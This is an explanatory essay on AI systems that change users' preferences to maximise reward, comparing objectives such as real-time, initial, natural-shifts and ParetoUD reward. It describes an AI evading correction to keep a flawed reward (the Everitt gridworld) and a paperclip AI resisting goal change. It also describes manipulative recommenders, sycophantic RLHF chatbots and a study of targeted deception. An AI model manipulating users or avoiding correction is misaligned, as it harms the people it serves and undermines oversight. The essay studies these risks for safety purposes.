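Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. The system maximises the total. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) examined the danger that such a system will change what users want in order to increase engagement, which they called "user tampering".

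Someone who clicks may not be content, as with Russell's users. The match with real-time reward is only about whose evaluation the system uses, so it doesn't imply that the evaluation is a good one.

Chatbots are harder to classify. The usual way to train them on people's comparisons of answers is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). If we treat each word or so of an answer as one step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the annotator who compares the answers reads to the end before she judges. By then the answer may have charmed her or convinced her that its author is an expert, and she judges the whole answer under that influence, including the sentences that charmed her. This would help to explain why such models can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear.

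If we treat the whole answer as one step instead, the same training looks myopic, because it rewards the model for its next answer and ignores the rest of the conversation. Carroll and colleagues accept both descriptions. Other arrangements would be easier to classify. A single rating at the end of a long conversation would be close to final reward, and a rating after every reply would be close to real-time reward if developers trained the model to maximise the total. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) reports that a model trained to get a thumbs-up from users very occasionally engaged in targeted manipulation or deception.

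These comparisons depend on generous assumptions. The system must be able to tell a person's cognitive state from what it observes, so that it can learn how people in different states respond. Any two people in the same state must change in the same way, so that the system can apply to Alice what it learned from strangers. Training must also cover the states that later users will be in. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they are simplifying, and that calling an annotator's reaction to each new word a change of preference stretches the term.

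The annotator and Alice are also different people. Rewarding a model for pleasing annotators directly encourages it to influence them, though an annotator may read one answer and never see the model again. Whether the model also influences users depends on what it learned in training. A model that learned to flatter will probably flatter everyone, but it is less clear that it would learn to spend months calming someone down.

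When the assumptions fail, the reward function mixes judgements that many people made at different times and in different moods. Carroll and colleagues expect that maximising it would still create influence incentives, because nobody chose the mixture to sensibly balance anyone's earlier and later selves. Their argument is plausible but much looser than the one about Bob.

### Fanatics and yes-men

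Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who called for a science of preference change, describes the basic problem in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. People can acquire almost any values through drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda. If an AI's task is to satisfy human preferences and it can influence them, we should expect it to influence them. It would choose the values that are easiest to satisfy and turn people into "engineered fanatics" who hold them.

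Armstrong considers a way to detect such an AI. Suppose it could turn a man into a stamp collector and score 10 for satisfying him, or into a gardener and score 8. It will make him a stamp collector. If we double all the scores for gardening, it will make him a gardener instead, because gardening is now worth 16. An AI with no power over his tastes would act the same after the change, helping him with whichever hobby he had. So if what people end up valuing depends on an apparently harmless detail like this, the AI is probably choosing their values for them.

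The test would work on fanatics, but Armstrong recognizes that it fails if the AI instead produces yes-men, who agree to whatever it suggests. Yes-men are convenient for the AI under almost any scoring, so it would create them whether or not we had doubled anything, and the test would not detect the manipulation.

Bob is a mild version of the fanatic, since he ends up with a particular set of views that the system can easily cater to. The yes-man is an extreme version of Alice, because he would endorse anything the assistant did to him, not just the soothing.

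### A goal that the AI can move

AI researchers often expect a capable AI to protect its goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would resist an engineer who tried to change that goal to making stamps, because it would then make fewer paperclips. The father who refuses to stop caring about his children is in a similar position.

This reasoning offers no protection if the AI's goal is to give people what they value. When people's values change, the goal stays the same, and only what the AI must do to achieve it changes. The AI therefore has no reason to resist the change and may have a reason to bring it about. If it can alter people's values, it has some control over what its goal requires. Similarly, a cook told to serve whatever a family likes best could spend years mastering their favourite dishes, or he could get them to prefer something easier to make, such as toast.

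How much an AI can change what people want depends on how far people can change and what the AI is able to do to them. Parents, schools, churches and advertisers already change what people value without intervening directly in their brains, and a very capable AI could presumably do at least as much. If hundreds of millions of people take its advice, it will affect what they care about whichever advice it gives, and an instruction to serve their values doesn't specify which of these effects it should prefer.

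An AI clever enough to satisfy people by changing what they want would probably also see that they didn't mean it to. But it could understand what they meant without having any motive to act on it. We could try to supply the motive by telling the AI to do what people meant, as long as it couldn't also change their minds about what that was.

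## Can an AI be made to go by the preferences a person has now?

If an AI's score depends only on what someone wants now, the AI can't raise it by changing what she will want later. Developers taking this approach would score everything that happens to Alice, including her contented months, by what she wants before the soothing begins.

The sceptic who thought Alice's objection confused would instead treat her cognitive state as part of the overall state and use one reward function for everything. The reward for a step would then be R(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁), where θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are her cognitive states before and after it. Carroll and colleagues reply that if each step is judged by the preferences the person has at that step, this is just real-time reward, under which the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the proposal leaves open whose preferences to use, developers still have to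 choose.

Each column below is a single reward function of the kind the sceptic wants, applied to Bob.

| | Judged by Bob as he is at the time | Judged by natural Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, left alone | 10 | 10 |
| Natural Bob, shown conspiracies | −100 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob, left alone | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob, shown conspiracies | 100 | −100 |

The columns differ only once Bob has changed. The −100 in the last row is a judgement Bob makes now about a time when he will have other preferences. Alice's objection to being happily manipulated is the same sort of judgement, and the first column leaves out all such judgements. The sceptic can include them by using the second column, but must first decide that natural Bob should be the judge.

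Even the first column requires a choice between two versions of Bob, because a step can begin with natural Bob and end with influenced Bob. The column uses the Bob at the beginning. If it used the Bob at the end, the first conspiracy video would score 100.

### Keeping to the starting preferences

The second column is an example of *initial reward*, which scores every step by the preferences the person has at the start:

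U_IR(ξ) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If Bob starts with his natural preferences, three steps of conspiracies score −300, so the AI leaves him alone. Planning further ahead doesn't change this, because each extra step of conspiracies lowers the score by another 110 relative to doing nothing.

Developers come close to making an AI go by a person's current preferences if they first learn what the person wants and then train the system on that fixed record. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained like this for a man called Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

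Bob has a similar problem if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he installs the system. Showing him conspiracies then scores 100 per step and leaving him alone scores −100, so the AI keeps showing them. If he recovered his natural preferences and wanted it to stop, the AI would influence him into wanting conspiracies again. Holding a person to the preferences recorded at one time is called *lock-in*. The term comes from debates about whether advanced AI could make the values of whole societies permanent, but here it applies to one person using one system. Asking Bob every month what he wants might not end the lock-in, because he will keep asking for more conspiracies as long as the system keeps him influenced.

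An AI that maximizes initial reward can also move people away from the initial preferences it goes by. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and the AI pushes him into it and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues score his unhappiness at −10 for each step he remains a poet. Suppose that before he started, he scored each of those steps at 10. A hundred steps then total 1,000 on the AI's objective and −1,000 by his preferences as a poet. The AI would act the same way however unhappy he became, because its objective counts only his initial preferences.

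An AI that ignores Derek's future preferences still has an influence incentive, because its best policies make him a poet, and becoming a poet changes him. The AI gains nothing by making him easier to please, since it never consults his later preferences. It would score just as well if he went on loving poetry, so his misery is a side effect.

Other influence is less accidental, because what people want affects what they do. Carroll and colleagues adapt a cooking game in which a player and a robot make soup together. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished soups, but doing a task makes her like it more. Putting a single onion in a pot would move her tastes halfway towards adding onions, and she would then deliver fewer soups. A robot that goes by her starting preferences therefore has an incentive to stand between her and the pot, even when the onion would raise their score in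 the game. It has to take her later tastes into account because they determine what she will do next.

### Following the preferences as they change

An AI could also go by the person's current preferences and switch to the new ones whenever they change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a design like this for a different problem, in which a machine tampers with the program that computes its own reward. At step k, the agent predicts the states its actions would lead to and scores them by the reward function it has at step k. Its objective becomes Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which scores each future state by the function in force at that time. Installing a function that gives higher rewards no longer helps, because the agent would judge the results by the old one.

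The agent's preferences may still change, and it can either take this into account when it plans or plan as though they will stay the same. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent moves objects around a grid. Its designers want it to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks out, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain tiles changes the function directly. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and collects everything. An agent that judges by its current function and anticipates the correction avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though no correction were coming, it has no reason to avoid the user, and after the correction it collects diamonds as intended.

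An assistant that anticipated Alice's changes of mind would try to prevent them, including the honest ones. One that ignored them would plan each day as though her preferences that day would never change. Carroll and colleagues note that repeatedly replanning with a person's current reward function is essentially this second design, and they work out what it would do in their examples.

| | Keeps to the starting preferences | Follows the current preferences |
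|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Bob, influenced at the start, after a chance recovery | Influences him again | Leaves him alone |
| Derek | Makes him a poet and keeps him one | Makes him a poet, then stops pushing once he is unhappy |
| Tired Diana | Leaves her on the couch | Leaves her on the couch |

Following current preferences is clearly better for Derek, and for Bob if he has recovered. But an assistant that does this will still push Derek into a life he will dislike, and will keep showing Bob conspiracy theories for as long as he wants them. It also won't protect Alice if someone else, such as an advertiser or a cult, changes what she wants, because it will immediately start working for her new preferences.

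Such an assistant also can't help people keep their resolutions. A crew that always followed Ulysses' current wishes would untie him when he begged, and the assistant would order Alice's burger as soon as she asked. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between their two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Alice wants both. A craving is the sort of accident she wants protection from, but she may also sincerely change her mind.

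Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to influence that function, if two assumptions hold. The function must be *private*, meaning that it doesn't affect the state of the world. It must also be *state-based*, meaning that it scores what happens in the world and not which reward functions will be in force later. These assumptions are reasonable for a program inside a machine, though Everitt and colleagues warn that they often won't fully hold.

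The assumptions that preferences are private and state-based seem much less reasonable if the reward function represents what a person wants. The soup player's preferences aren't private, because they determine where she walks and what she picks up. A robot that replanned by her current tastes would still have a reason to keep her away from the onions. Anyone who objects to being happily manipulated has preferences that aren't state-based, since they care about what they will want later as well as what will happen to them. The argument that the AI will leave people's preferences alone therefore doesn't apply to people who care about their own preferences.

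### Static and dynamic alignment

The same choice arises for AI systems that serve many people over many years. The essay *static vs dynamic alignment* calls an AI statically aligned if it reflects people's desires at the time of training, and dynamically aligned if it adapts to their current desires. It argues that developers are more likely to produce static alignment, because the training is simpler, but that dynamic alignment would be better. A dynamically aligned AI would keep up with changes in what people want and would be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it.

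Static alignment risks lock-in on a larger scale. If developers had trained an AI on the values of 1900 and everyone had relied on it since, we would probably find its advice about women and animals appalling, unless it had persuaded us to agree with it. A statically aligned AI also might not hold Alice to her own earlier preferences, since it may have learned the desires of strangers in training.

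"Adapts to current desires" can describe two very different systems. One has the lasting goal that people get whatever they want at the time. It will follow their new wishes, but it also has a reason to make those wishes easy to satisfy, like a cook who teaches a family to prefer toast because toast is easy to make. The other acts on today's wishes without planning to satisfy tomorrow's. It has no such reason to make people easier to please, though it may still influence them as a side effect. Both systems change course when people change their minds, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from that alone. The first might also accept every correction people gave it while influencing which corrections they wanted to give.

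A system that follows current preferences must also find out what they are, and people's answers vary. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) measured how unstable laypeople's choices were over a period of days in hypothetical decisions about who should receive a kidney. Some of that instability may be real moral change and some may be noise. The study concludes that choices alone don't fully explain why people changed, and that researchers need other feedback, such as the concepts behind the choices. An AI that treated every fluctuation as a new preference would be hard to rely on. If it waited for preferences to settle, it would hold people to their old ones in the meantime.

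"Now" is also ambiguous because a person can have several kinds of preference at once. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. When Alice asks for a burger, she may want both the burger and to be healthy, so an instruction to follow her current preferences doesn't determine what the assistant should order.

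### Scoring the change itself

Alice could avoid some of these problems if she could tell the assistant directly which changes in herself she would mind. She can't do that with the reward functions in a DR-MDP, because R_θ(s, a, s') depends on θ, the cognitive state she judges from, but not on the cognitive state she will be in.

Suppose the assistant says something soothing to Alice after a bad day. The remark might comfort her and leave her values alone, or it might finally make her stop caring about her health. If the action and the outward events are the same in both cases, R_θ₀(s, a, s') has to give both the same score, even though Alice would welcome the first and dread the second. She could give all soothing a very low score, much as natural Bob does with conspiracy videos, but then she would lose the harmless kind too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest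 letting reward functions evaluate transitions between reward functions, which might capture more clearly what makes an influence legitimate.

One way to write the extension is

U(ξ) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

The sceptic's function also took θₜ and θₜ₊₁ as inputs, but it didn't specify whose preferences to judge by. Here the subscript specifies Alice's starting preferences, and the terms in brackets let her use them to judge what she turns into. This is a step-by-step version of the u_θ(w, θ') that we used to rank whole lives.

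Suppose Alice scores the comfort of a soothing remark at 2 and the loss of her concern for her health at −50. If a remark has a 10 percent chance of causing that loss, its expected score is 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3, and the assistant should keep quiet. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected score is 2 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.5, and the assistant should comfort her. The score also depends on the action, so she can give the same change a less negative score when an honest conversation brings it about. The formula can therefore represent preferences about how one's preferences change, as well as preferences about the result.

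But the formula breaks the assumption that rewards are state-based. If the assistant scores −50 whenever Alice loses her concern, whatever the cause, it has a reason to prevent that loss and might keep her away from a friend who argues that life is too short for salads. She could avoid this by applying the −50 only to changes that the assistant causes. The assistant would then have no reason to interfere with the friend, but also no reason to warn her about a manipulative advertiser. Perhaps she could set different scores for friends and advertisers, but she would need to anticipate a great many cases.

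The formula also doesn't specify who should assign the scores. If Bob starts out already influenced, he may want to remain a conspiracy theorist and give any change in his views −1,000. An AI that used his scores would entrench his views more firmly than before.

### Asking people how they want to change

To use such an objective, an AI has to find out people's meta-preferences. Researchers have proposed several ways to protect users from recommender systems without asking about these, such as penalising a system for moving people's preferences away from how they would otherwise have developed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people welcome some of the changes that recommendations cause. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A system that preserved his dislike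 wouldn't help him, and an analysis of causes alone can't distinguish a change he would welcome from one he would resent.

Ashton and Franklin also warn that a conflict between what someone likes and what they approve of doesn't show what they want to like in future. A woman may enjoy a trashy film and wish she didn't, but it doesn't follow that she wants to stop enjoying such films. An AI would have to ask her that separately.

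They suggest that a system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone could ask for consent before showing it, a little like film ratings that warn people about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it had inferred that a man loves 1970s musicals, he could reply that this doesn't fit his wider preferences, and the system could then treat his recent viewing as an anomaly.

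Franklin and colleagues give a more theoretical reason for asking: developers can't avoid the question by consulting an idealised Alice, because even the choice of ideal conditions is a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and an AI that considered only what they prefer when calm would overrule them on this point.

Asking beforehand would also distinguish Bob from Diana if she told her AI trainer, on a day when she wasn't tired, that she wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise. Their first-order scores are identical, so the original model doesn't contain this information.

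But meta-preferences can also change, and an AI may be able to change them. Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could aim to change its users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with the users' approval, and they leave open how easy this would be. Alice's assistant did something similar, since she ended up endorsing its influence. If the AI always follows her original answer, it locks in her meta-preferences, but if it asks her again after a year of soothing, she will tell it to carry on.

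*Constructive Alignment* proposes treating meta-preferences as limits on which policies an AI may use while pursuing someone's well-being. But the specific limits are the paper's own choices, as it acknowledges, and Alice might not agree with them. One is that the person, judging from her final preference state θ_T, should endorse what happened. The soothed Alice does endorse it, so this limit alone wouldn't protect her.

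The way an AI asks for consent can also influence the answer. "Would you like to feel less anxious about food?" and "Would you like to stop caring about your health?" could both describe the soothing. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. To ask for informed consent, a system must also be able to predict how each recommendation will change someone, and a system that can do this has much of the knowledge it would need to manipulate her.

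Sometimes a person may have no settled preference for an AI to go by. Franklin and colleagues observe that people in unfamiliar situations often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and how someone presents the issue. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly describes people as forming preferences in new contexts through reflection, rather than having them ready beforehand, and uses a language model to guide that reflection. This may well help people work out what they think, but if Alice first forms a view about being soothed while talking to the assistant that would soothe her, the assistant has partly shaped that view.

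Changes that a person can't imagine are harder still. Someone who has never been a vampire may have no view about whether she would like to want blood, and an AI may one day be able to change people in ways that nobody has thought to describe. She can still have views about how such changes happen. She may not know what being a vampire would be like but be sure that she doesn't want anyone to turn her into one without asking. Such a preference can cover changes she has never thought of, so it may be the most useful one for an AI to learn. But the AI can't ask about every change, because almost anything it says to her will change her a little, and it would have to question her constantly.

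## Can an AI objective allow preferences to change but rule out manipulation?

An AI can't ask Alice about every change it might cause, so its developers also need an objective that handles the changes it hasn't asked her about. The objective should leave her free to tire of salads or fall in love with opera, but give the AI no reason to soothe her. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Three of them, real-time, final and initial reward, either turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keep him one if he already is, and the other five are meant to do better.

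### How the person would have developed anyway

*Natural shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that step if the AI had done nothing:

U_NS(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Suppose a girl has a 70 percent chance of loving jazz by next summer if the AI does nothing. If she would rate a concert 8 as a jazz lover and 2 otherwise, a concert next summer scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. The AI can't raise this score by making her love jazz, because the score uses the 70 percent chance whatever the AI does. Unlike initial reward, the score accounts for changes she would have gone through anyway.

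If left alone, Bob keeps his natural preferences, so every conspiracy video scores −100 and the AI shows him none. Now suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when he installs the system. Doing nothing would restore his natural preferences after one step, so the AI scores the first step as influenced Bob would and the rest as natural Bob would. Over ten steps, its best plan is to show him one last video and then stop, for a total of 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. This is much better than lock-in. But if the system replans at every step, using Bob's current preferences as the new starting point, each plan will begin with one last video, so it will never stop showing them. Carroll and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a system that replans this way.

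Derek and the clickbait reader both do badly under this objective. Left alone, Derek would go on longing to be a poet, so the AI makes him one and ignores his misery. If the site had shown the reader only news, she would still trust it and would rate a clickbait headline 8. The AI therefore shows her ten such headlines and counts 80 points, although she likes the first one, is fed up with the other nine, and would actually give the ten a total of 17.

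An AI with this objective also doesn't aim to help people develop better than they would have on their own. If a boy would never have come to enjoy mathematics by himself, the AI judges his mathematics lessons by the preferences he would have had without them, however much he has come to enjoy them. If a man would naturally develop a gambling habit, his assistant judges his evenings by a gambler's preferences.

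Carroll and colleagues' *constrained real-time reward* forbids influence outright. The AI maximises real-time reward, but may only use policies under which the person develops exactly as she would have without it:

maximise E[Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

The condition prevents the AI from gaining by changing the person. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies it. If the system could also show him videos about birds that left his outlook as it would have been anyway, it could pick the ones he liked best.

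But almost everything people find useful makes them at least slightly different from how they would otherwise have been. An assistant that does Alice's tax return gives her a free Sunday, and she may spend it discovering that she likes pottery. The condition can also require the AI to stand by while someone else does harm. If Alice would otherwise have joined a cult, an assistant that talks her out of it violates the condition, because it has changed how she develops.

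*Myopic reward* reduces the incentive to manipulate by having the AI maximise only E[R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], the expected score for the next step. It leaves natural Bob alone because the first video would lose 110 points and the gains come later. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. Clickbait shows that influence can also raise the score within a single step, and Carroll and colleagues add that even quite elaborate influence can do this. A chatbot trained only on people's approval of its next answer may learn to guess what sort of person it is talking to and slant its answer to please them. Myopic systems are also less useful, because they would reject something like a good course of physiotherapy, which hurts at first and helps later.

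### Picking the right judge

If one of a person's possible standpoints is the correct one, developers could simply use it throughout. *Privileged reward* does this with a chosen standpoint θ*:

U_PR(ξ) = Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Under this objective, the AI never shows Bob conspiracies if natural Bob is the judge, and always does if influenced Bob is. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the objective as long as someone chooses the judge well. But they doubt that any general formula could make that choice, because Bob and Diana have the same scores, yet many people side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana.

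The most ambitious candidate for θ* is coherent extrapolated volition, or what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky meant it to cover humanity's shared wishes, but it applies equally to one person. It would let Alice's preferences change, since the ideal Alice may disagree with the present one. It also suggests a definition of manipulation, which Byrnes considers in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. On this definition, an AI manipulates people when it moves them away from the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and counsels them when it moves them towards those conclusions.

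Nobody can occupy such a standpoint. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient and able to perceive everything, so we can't bring Alice into that state and ask her what she wants. We could try to infer the ideal Alice's wishes from what the real Alice does, but we would need a model of her mistakes. Researchers commonly assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the option's value to them. Someone who values salads at 3 and burgers at 1 would then choose the salad about 88 percent of the time. Suppose Alice chooses the burger 88 percent of the time. She might value burgers 2 points more than salads, or she might value salads more and be bad at resisting temptation. Her choices fit both explanations, and Carroll and colleagues cite results that people's biases can't in general be learned from their behaviour.

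It is also unclear what the ideal Alice would conclude. Byrnes asks whether a person given infinite time to reflect would go mad, and what we should do if so. He also asks what fraction of people would reach true beliefs through ideal reflection, and whether an AI aiming at the results of that reflection would still let people correct it now. Some people may have contradictory desires that reflection wouldn't reconcile. The earlier Alice and the soothed Alice might still disagree after ideal reflection, so developers would have to choose which of them does the reflecting. If the AI always starts from Alice as she is today, it can influence the result by changing her first.

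Judging changes from the right standpoint may not protect a person from being changed. Derek's initial standpoint was privileged, and the AI that followed it still turned him into a different person.

### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that avoids picking a judge. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become would like it at least as much as having no AI:

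E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | π] ≥ E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | π_noop], for every θ in Θ

*ParetoUD* then selects a *Pareto efficient* policy from this group, meaning that no other policy in the group is better for one self without being worse for another. The objective allows influence only if no self would rather have gone without it.

In Bob's case this leaves only inaction. Suppose a policy is expected to show him k conspiracy videos over H steps. Natural Bob values the policy at 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k and inaction at 10H, so he accepts the policy only if k is zero. He would reject even a one in a million chance of a single video. Influenced Bob values the policy at −100H + 200k, so he wants k to be as large as possible, but the policy also needs natural Bob's agreement. Inaction passes even though influenced Bob hates it, because a policy only has to be no worse than inaction.

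The objective does better with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI could talk Taylor into either career. Taylor would then prefer whichever career resulted, but as a cook or a teacher would consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the objective permits either career. It doesn't determine which one the AI should choose, though, and an AI that picks one at random and argues for it has decided a great deal about Taylor's life.

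Cases like Taylor's are probably rare, because every self the AI could produce has a veto, including those it never would produce. If the AI could persuade Alice to hate music, the Alice who hates music has a veto, so the AI may not play her a song. The more persuasive the AI becomes, the more selves it could produce and the less it may do. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the objective for recommending inaction so often. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is very cautious, but suggest that if the AI can do nothing that every self would welcome, people should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

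However, ParetoUD isn't always cautious enough. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. His AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and, since he always falls one short, drinks two. He currently scores each day −1. Once frightened, he scores each day −5, because he worries and still misses his target. ParetoUD still recommends frightening him, because both his current self and his frightened self would rather he drank two units than one. The frightened self is anxious whichever amount he drinks, so his anxiety doesn't affect the comparison. ParetoUD takes account of each self's preferences about how much he drinks, but not about which self he becomes.

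The table shows what the five objectives recommend in the earlier cases, for people who start with their original preferences.

| | Bob | Derek | The reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her on the couch |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her on the couch |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait at first | Leaves her on the couch |
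| Privileged | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her on the couch |

The two objectives that avoid turning anyone into a poet or a victim of clickbait do so by always showing news, which counts as inaction here.

### Taking away the incentive

Other researchers have tried to remove an AI's incentive to change people. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed one method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Developers draw a diagram of how the AI's actions lead to reward and mark some part of the world as *delicate*, meaning the AI shouldn't use it as a means to an end. They then train the AI only on the reward that its actions produce by routes that don't pass through the delicate part.

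Suppose Alice's preferences are delicate. A soothing remark would give her 1 point of comfort this evening and, by changing her preferences, a total of 50 more points over the rest of the year. A joke would give her 2 points and change nothing else. An ordinary system compares 51 with 2 and makes the soothing remark, while a path-specific system leaves out the 50 points that come from changing her preferences, so it compares 1 with 2 and tells the joke.

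This removes the incentive that made Alice's original assistant manipulative. But the path-specific system would still make the remark if it gave her 3 points of comfort, and her concern for her health would disappear as a side effect. Its objective neither rewards nor penalizes changing her. Carroll and colleagues consider the method implicitly similar to natural shifts reward, because it too evaluates outcomes using preferences that the AI hasn't influenced. The same objections therefore apply to it.

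Developers also have to decide what to mark as delicate. If they mark Alice's preferences but not her beliefs, the assistant can still gain by misleading her about burgers. If they mark her beliefs as well, an AI tutor gets no credit when she passes an exam because of what it taught her.

A related danger arises when a system learns what people want as it acts. Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a household robot whose job is either cooking or washing, depending on how a lever is set, and who can reach the lever itself. If the robot cooks some pizzas and then sets the lever to "cook", it counts as having done the right job. An AI that learns its goal by asking Alice is in a similar position if it can affect her answers.

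Armstrong and several co-authors proposed two conditions to prevent this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI's actions can't change what it should expect to learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if what the AI learns depends only on facts that its actions don't affect. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still allow manipulation. For example, suppose an AI planning a man's Saturday thinks he is equally likely to prefer swimming or chess, and the weather is equally likely to be good or bad. The AI can ask him which he prefers, or it can persuade him to prefer swimming if the sun is out and chess if it rains. Either way, he has a 50 percent chance of ending up preferring swimming, so if these are the AI's only options, the process is unriggable. But the weather will suit him only half the time if the AI asks him, and always if it persuades him.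 An uninfluenceable process rules out the persuasion, because persuading him would make the answer depend on the weather instead of on what he was already like.

An AI that learns uninfluenceably should treat Alice's answers as evidence about some fixed fact. If the fact is what she wanted on the day before she installed it, soothing her achieves nothing, because it can't change what she wanted then and only makes her later answers worse evidence. But this is initial reward, with its risk of lock-in. If the fact is how she would have developed without the AI, the objective is natural shifts reward. If it is what she would want after ideal reflection, the objective is extrapolated volition. Each choice removes the incentive to manipulate Alice, because the AI can't change the fact it is judged by. That is a large benefit, but developers still have to choose which fact to use.

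### Penalising changes in users

Developers can also penalize a recommender system for shifting people's preferences too far. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They argued that before releasing a recommender, developers should estimate how it would change users' preferences, judge whether those changes are acceptable, and if necessary train it to avoid the unacceptable ones.

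The experiment used simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what a recommender showed them. The researchers trained a model to infer these preferences from the users' past choices, without direct access to the preferences themselves, and to predict how each user would respond to recommenders not yet deployed. The researchers also defined a region of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without the system's interference, and penalised a recommender for moving users outside it.

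The model estimated the simulated users' preferences well and predicted how new recommenders would affect them. Recommenders trained to stay in the safe region avoided manipulative behaviour and still got users to engage. This suggests that developers can restrain a recommender without giving up all of its value. We can't tell from the simulation how much they would give up with real people, because the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed and assumed that they knew how a user's preferences lead to choices, and real people may not follow those rules.

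### An objective with several limits

*Constructive Alignment*, published in February 2026, combines several of these ideas. It treats some influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and often good, and tries to govern how that influence happens. The AI maximises R̂*(τ), an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole course of events τ. Well-being includes getting what one wants and objective goods, so Alice's health could count even after she stops caring about it. The AI may use only policies that respect certain limits, four of which have formulas. The table applies them to the version of Alice's case in which she has no false beliefs.

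| Limit | Condition | Alice's soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh | Passes, and may do better than leaving her alone |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ_θ(t) ≤ B, and Δ_θ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t | Fails if the bounds are tight enough |
| Epistemic integrity | Expected error in relevant beliefs doesn't grow | Passes |

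D_coh measures how much a person's wants, goals, identity and values conflict, and γ discounts conflicts in the distant future. The soothing may reduce this conflict, because Alice used to want both burgers and good health and now mostly wants burgers. An assistant could also make someone who is both miserly and generous more coherent by removing the generosity.

D_refl measures regret as judged from θ_T, the person's final state, so the soothed Alice passes. *Constructive Alignment* mentions that one could instead require endorsement over a longer period, but this wouldn't help if the period began after the soothing had worked. A limit that also used θ₀, her state at the start, would catch the soothing.

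A fifth limit, which has no formula, requires an AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. This may protect Alice at first. But once she has been soothed, she gives clear and steady answers, so the AI becomes less unsure and the limit protects her less.

That leaves the bound on influence, unless the damage to her health is bad enough to make the soothing score poorly in the first place. The bound relies on a comparison between the AI's policy π and a baseline policy π₀:

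Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here E_π[θₜ] is the average preference state the AI would produce by time t, E_π₀[θₜ] is the average under the baseline, and d is the distance between them. The paper leaves the choice of d open. Suppose we rate Alice's concern for her health from 0 to 10. It would stay at 8 without the assistant, but the assistant's soothing lowers it by 0.2 a week. After 30 weeks it has fallen to 2, so the distance is 6. If δ_max is 1, the assistant has to stop lowering it after five weeks.

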